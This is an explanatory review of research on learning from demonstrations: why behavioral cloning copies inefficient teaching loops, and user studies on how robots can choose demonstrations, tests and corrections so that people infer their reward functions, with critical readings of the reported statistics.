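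A program that copies a teaching demonstration can perform badly if the demonstration is inefficient. Suppose a demonstrator shows that tiles A and B are both safe by stepping A, B, A, B, A, B before going on to the goal. She always moves from A to B, but from B she returns to A twice and goes on to the goal once. A program that copies her most common action in each state will return to A every time it reaches B, and will never reach the goal. A program that copies her actions in proportion to how often she took them will go on to the goal with probability 1/3 on each visit to B. It will visit B three times on average, as she did, but more than six times in about 9 percent of attempts.

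Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change these proportions. Including the program's own recent moves in its input helps, because it can then learn to leave after the third visit. But it still learns to perform the entire demonstration each time, including the parts that were only meant to teach it.

IRL avoids this problem if the learner uses the loops as evidence about the tiles and then plans its own route. When MLIRL's weights are held at or below zero, the best route never includes a loop, however many the demonstrator made. The constraint and the planning together prevent the loops, so a learner that only copies the demonstrator doesn't have this protection.

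Caselles-Dupré and colleagues provide some evidence about copying in their block-stacking task, with 100 showing demonstrations per goal. Their best learner split its training equally between demonstrations and its own practice, and treated every demonstrated step as worth 4 points, one more than the task's highest reward. They compared it with three alternatives.

| Learner | Goals inferred | Goals reached |
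|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and practice | 69.2% | 89.4% |
| The same, with behavioral cloning added | 2.3% | 52.5% |
| Demonstrations and practice, but rewards only for demonstrations | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Demonstrations only, without practice | 5.3% | 6.2% |

Adding behavioral cloning reduced the learner's accuracy at inferring goals to about chance, or 2.9 percent with 35 goals. The researchers explain that this learner infers a goal by comparing how probable its own policy makes the demonstrated actions under each goal. Cloning changes those probabilities directly, so the comparison is no longer informative.

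The experiment didn't train copiers on ordinary demonstrations for comparison, so these failures don't establish that showing is bad for them. The networks were also trained from scratch, in 2022. A robot policy that has already learned from a large collection of demonstrations would probably do better than 6 percent, but prior training alone wouldn't let it tell which movements were part of the task and which were part of the lesson. A designer who knows which recordings are lessons could use those to infer the reward function and have the program copy only the ordinary performances.

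## User studies in which machines demonstrate to people

People also need to learn a machine's objectives so they can predict its behavior. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows the car puts safety far above speed will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened.

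Passengers could learn a self-driving car's reward function by riding in the car for long enough, but most trips reveal little. On an empty highway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit. Huang and colleagues programmed a simulated car to pick traffic situations in which its behavior would reveal its reward function. As with SCOT, the algorithm that finds a short lesson for an ideal IRL learner, the car always drives optimally and chooses only which situations to demonstrate.

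### Learners who can't tell similar trajectories apart

The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as its distance from other cars. In the model, the passenger knows the features, considers many candidate sets of weights and updates his belief in each by Bayes' rule after every example. An exact learner, the kind SCOT assumes, rejects any candidate that would have produced even a slightly different path. In the simulator, one example was enough for this learner to rule out every other candidate, because each would have changed the path at least slightly. A real passenger would not notice such small differences.

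Huang and colleagues modeled a less precise learner, who measures the distance d between the trajectory he saw and the one each candidate would have produced. In one version, he keeps only the candidates for which d is below a cutoff. In the other, a candidate's probability falls gradually as d grows, in proportion to exp(−λd), where λ sets how sensitive he is to the difference.

They also tried three ways to measure d:

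- the reward that the observed trajectory loses, under the candidate's weights, compared with the candidate's best one
- the average physical distance between the two trajectories
- whether the two trajectories use the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car

Suppose that in one situation the car would merge 20 meters behind another car, while two more cautious candidates would merge 21 and 22 meters behind it. In a second situation, the car would cut in front, while both cautious candidates would drop far back. A learner who perceives trajectories exactly could tell the car from the other candidates in either situation, but a learner who can't distinguish trajectories less than 3 meters apart could do so only in the second.

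The algorithm chose from 21,216 situations on a three-lane highway with one other car. It repeatedly added the example that most raised the learner's belief in the true weights, up to ten examples. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff and λ to values that produced lessons with many different examples, because they assumed people need more than one or two. They didn't measure how precisely people compare trajectories.

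### Predicting how a car will drive

In one study, 191 people took part online, and the analysis covered the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched a lesson about a car's driving style, designed for either an exact learner or one of five approximate learners. For each of six new situations, participants then chose from four trajectories the one that best matched that style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted as a positive score if they were right and a negative score if they were wrong.

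Most of the approximate models produced scores not much better than the exact model's, even though their lessons contained more examples. The number of examples barely correlated with performance (r = 0.03). Lessons based on physical distance did best and those based on reward did worst, but the effect of the distance measure was not statistically significant (p = .07). It made no detectable difference whether the modeled learner rejected candidates outright or gradually lost confidence in them.

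The lesson that combined physical distance with a cutoff did better than the lesson designed for an exact learner (p = .025). But Huang and colleagues chose it for this comparison because it had scored highest of the five, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below .01.

For comparison, another 28 people, after exclusions, watched the car drive in eight randomly selected situations. People shown the best lesson scored higher than this group, but not significantly (p = .23). The exact learner's lesson appeared to do worse than the random one.

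The participants' mistakes followed a pattern that the models had not predicted. People who had seen the car merge only in front of another car tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn behavior directly, or first predict a general strategy and then fill in the details. Another possibility is that people assumed the lesson was complete, like the preschoolers who stopped exploring a toy after a teacher demonstrated one function.

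Huang and colleagues then added examples so that the lesson covered every strategy the car might use. With these additions, the best lesson did better than the random one (p = .049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = .159). This is weak evidence for the learner model, because the first result is barely significant and the two p-values don't test the difference between the two lessons. The overall benefit of covering every strategy is also uncertain, because the paper reports p = .07 but its test statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to about .18.

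### Making the shortest lesson easier to follow

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to adapt SCOT to teach people. They used three grid games. In one, a robot delivers a package and loses points for every move and for entering mud. In another, it chooses between two goals, and in the third, it can pick up a skateboard that reduces the points lost on later moves. Plain shapes and colors stood for the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge of those objects.

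The researchers told participants which features mattered but not how much each was worth. After watching the robot, participants drew the best path on six new maps in each game. A path counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward.

In the first experiment, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations per game. One group saw the demonstrations that SCOT selected, which leave the smallest range of possible weights, and the other two groups saw less informative ones. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations drew the best path 61 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after moderately informative demonstrations and 67 percent after the least informative ones. These differences were not significant (p = .30), though 18 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest advantage for any set of demonstrations. But participants tended to give lower ratings for informativeness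 to demonstrations that would tell an ideal learner more (p = .04).

A second experiment, with 108 people and five demonstrations per game, tested two ways to make lessons easier. One was scaffolding, which meant starting with less informative demonstrations and building up to SCOT's. The other was to remove clutter and make consecutive demonstrations look alike except for the change that mattered. If the only difference between two maps is a new patch of mud, and the robot now takes a detour, the learner can see why.

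Scaffolding had no overall effect (p = .98), and presenting the same demonstrations in reverse order worked just as well. On the hardest maps, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46 percent correct, compared with 34 percent for people who built up to them (p = .05).

The visual changes helped on the hardest maps, where people drew the best path 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar demonstrations (p < .001). The changes had no reliable effect on the easier maps or overall (p = .13). People who saw the clearer demonstrations also rated them as more puzzling and more effortful, though Lee and colleagues think this was partly due to how they worded the questions.

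### Why an ideal lesson can fail a person

SCOT searches for a lesson with no redundancy, so a learner who misses one demonstration may not get that information elsewhere. Suppose a lesson has three demonstrations, each making a different point, and a person remembers each with probability 0.8. The probability of remembering all three is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Making each point once more, in a separate demonstration, would not help an ideal learner, but it would raise this person's probability of remembering every point to 0.96³, or about 0.88.

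A single demonstration can also contain too much new information. In the six-cell grid, an ideal learner can infer from the path from the top right both that white cells carry no bonus and that grey is at least three times as bad as white. A person would have to imagine the paths the robot didn't take and add up their rewards to work this out, and may notice only that the robot avoids grey. In the second experiment, the five demonstrations contained everything an ideal learner could have learned from optimal behavior, but no group averaged more than 50 percent on the hardest maps.

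People don't always reason about rewards. One of Lee and colleagues' participants described weighing what was "worth it or not", while another described memorizing patterns and matching movements to them. Copying patterns works best when the test resembles the lesson, which may explain why demanding demonstrations helped most on demanding maps. Comments about weighing rewards were more common in the second experiment than in the first, possibly because five demonstrations gave people enough examples to look for a reason behind the robot's behavior. But the comments were optional, and the instructions had already told everyone that a path's score depended on weighted features.

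### Choosing demonstrations that differ from expectations

Lee and colleagues also concluded that they had judged how informative a demonstration was by comparing it with the wrong alternatives. A standard IRL learner compares it with what would happen if the robot made one different move and then returned to its own best policy. People are more likely to compare it with what they expected the robot to do.

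*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) illustrates this with a delivery robot that loses 3 points for mud and 1 point for each move. The robot first takes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud. A person who sees this learns that mud is bad, but not how bad. On another map, where the detour would take four extra moves, the person may expect the robot to avoid the mud again. Instead, it goes straight through, which shows that the penalty for mud is less than the penalty for four moves. The second demonstration is informative because it contradicts what the first led the person to expect.

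Their algorithm represents a person's beliefs as a range of possible weights. It samples sets of weights from this range and works out which path a person who believed each set would expect. It then picks the demonstration that would most reduce the range, updates the range and repeats. The researchers combined this method with another kind of scaffolding, introducing features gradually. For example, the robot might first show how it trades off mud against extra moves, and add battery recharging later.

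They tested the methods on 216 people, with 54 in each of four groups, and excluded four people as outliers. The games were the delivery game, a version of the skateboard game, and a game with two kinds of costly tiles. The table gives the share of new maps on which people drew the best path.

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy maps | Hard maps | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
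| One different move | Together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One different move | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| What the person would expect | Together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| What the person would expect | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Taking people's expectations into account made no significant difference overall (p = .49). When the researchers combined the people who saw features introduced together with those who saw them introduced gradually, the method improved results on hard maps from 37 to 44 percent (p = .048) and lowered them on easy maps from 90 to 83 percent (p = .002). It also increased the mental effort people reported (p = .03). Introducing features gradually had no significant overall effect (p = .18).

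As the table shows, the harm on easy maps came entirely from the group that saw all the features together. Demonstrations that contradict a person's expectations may be confusing when they involve several features at once. People who saw the features gradually did as well as anyone else on easy maps and had the highest average on hard maps, but they also reported the most effort. The four groups did not differ significantly over all maps (p = .12).

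This algorithm doesn't observe the person. It plans each demonstration assuming that he learned exactly what the previous ones should have taught him. If he didn't learn what the two-move detour was meant to teach, his expectations for the next map will differ from the ones the algorithm assumes, and the next demonstration may not surprise him.

### Testing the learner between demonstrations

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, addressed this problem by having the robot test the person during the lesson. After a few related demonstrations, the person predicts the robot's path on a new map. If they get it wrong, they see the correct path next to their own. They then get another demonstration of the point they missed and another test. If they fail that test too, they get further tests with feedback until they succeed.

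The robot needs a model of his beliefs that can handle wrong answers. A model that permanently rules out reward weights can't, because a demonstration may have ruled out the weights that his wrong answer implies. Lee and colleagues used a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with many weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle is one set of reward weights that the person might believe in. After each demonstration or test answer, the particles that fit it keep their full weight and the others lose weight, more sharply the further they are from fitting. When the weight becomes concentrated on a few particles, the algorithm draws new ones. In Huang and colleagues' method, the candidates instead stay the same throughout the lesson.

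A simplified example uses four particles, with mud penalties of 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 5 moves. Each starts with a probability of 0.25, and whenever a particle doesn't fit a piece of evidence, its weight falls to a fifth of what it was.

| Evidence | 1 move | 2.5 moves | 3.5 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes a two-move detour | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Robot refuses a four-move detour | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
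| Person predicts a four-move detour in a test | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After the two demonstrations, the robot's model gives a probability of 0.08 that the person thinks mud is as bad as five moves. The person's wrong answer raises this to 0.31, which exactly undoes the effect of the second demonstration, so the robot should teach that point again.

The user study had 206 participants, and the analysis used data from 204 of them, divided equally among three kinds of lesson. Each person learned a delivery game and a skateboard game, then predicted the robot's path on six new maps for each game. The measure was regret, the difference in reward between the best path and the person's path. In all three groups, a typical lesson had 11 demonstrations and tests for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game.

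| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Demonstrations, tests, corrections and extra teaching after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced regret by 43 percent compared with demonstrations alone (p = .027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33 (p = .014). Judging from the averages, regret fell much less in the delivery game, from about 0.22 to 0.15. The skateboard game was harder because the value of fetching the skateboard depends on how far away it is and how far the robot then has to travel.

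This is the clearest improvement in these studies, but it doesn't show that the particle filter was responsible. The middle group, which got no extra teaching after mistakes, achieved about 70 percent of the reduction. Both groups that took tests practiced predicting paths, the skill the final test measured, while the third group only watched. A fairer test of the belief model would compare the full method with one that gives as many tests and extra demonstrations but chooses them without the model.

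The groups did not differ significantly in how well people thought they understood the robot (p = .41). In the skateboard game, people found the lesson with tests and corrections less usable than demonstrations alone (p = .006). Some said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues also describe work by Qian and Unhelkar in which people could request particular demonstrations. The best results came from combining demonstrations the person chose with ones the machine chose.

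### Correcting and explaining a robot's mistakes

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Rithika Narayan tested whether people would learn more from being shown what the robot would not do. She kept the earlier lesson's demonstrations and maps but changed the tests. One group only predicted the robot's path, and another also explained their predictions in writing. A third group saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. Narayan chose the incorrect paths from common mistakes in the earlier research, such as going through mud when a two-move detour was better.

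Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The type of lesson had no significant effect on the share of best paths or on regret in either test. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting mistakes improves memory, because both of those groups drew more correct paths on the later test, while the group that only predicted drew fewer. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed (p = .59 for correct paths and p = .23 for regret). With 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

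The written explanations are better evidence of how people learn from demonstrations than the optional comments in the earlier research. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 mostly discussed rewards, costs and trade-offs, and only 2 mostly referred to copying earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about rewards generally did better on the tests, but only one to four people used each of the other styles.

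### Teaching several people at once

In all of these studies, each person learned alone. A robot that teaches a group with one series of demonstrations can't adapt every demonstration to every learner. Suppose the true penalty for mud equals three moves, but one person believes it is one move and another believes it is five. If the robot takes a two-move detour around the mud, it surprises only the first person, who expected it to go through. If it goes through the mud to avoid a four-move detour, it surprises only the second. The group needs both demonstrations, although each person could have learned from one.

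The robot also has to track the two people's beliefs separately. Their beliefs average out to the correct one, that mud is as bad as three moves, so a robot that planned for the average learner would find nothing left to teach.

Narayan's lesson was a compromise of this kind because everyone saw the same demonstrations, which the algorithm had selected to address mistakes that learners were likely to make as a group. Her incorrect paths also targeted the most common mistake for each map. This approach is efficient if most learners share a misunderstanding, but it does little for someone with an unusual one. Tests could help a robot determine whether most of its learners share a misunderstanding.

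### Telling people the reward function

A machine that knows its reward function could also tell people the function directly. This would work well in a simple delivery game. If crossing mud loses 3 points and each move loses 1, a person can work out that a detour around the mud is worthwhile if it adds two moves but not if it adds four.

The car in Huang and colleagues' study shows why knowing the weights is not always enough. Its weights were −64 for being close to another car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for changing speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from its goal. The reward function squares or otherwise transforms several of these features before weighting them, so even a passenger who memorized all five weights couldn't use them to predict whether the car would merge in front of a truck. A demonstration shows the passenger the result of the calculation for one situation.

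The two methods can also work together. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function. This supports adding demonstrations to the numbers, but doesn't show that demonstrations would be better on their own. Lee and colleagues also relied partly on explanation in their own lessons, telling participants which features mattered and leaving them to infer only the weights.

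In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) compares demonstrations with direct explanations of the reward. He concludes that the best way to teach probably depends on the task. He also notes that informative demonstrations often reveal trade-offs that people would find hard to predict, such as how far a robot will go to avoid mud. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) returned to the two methods in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.
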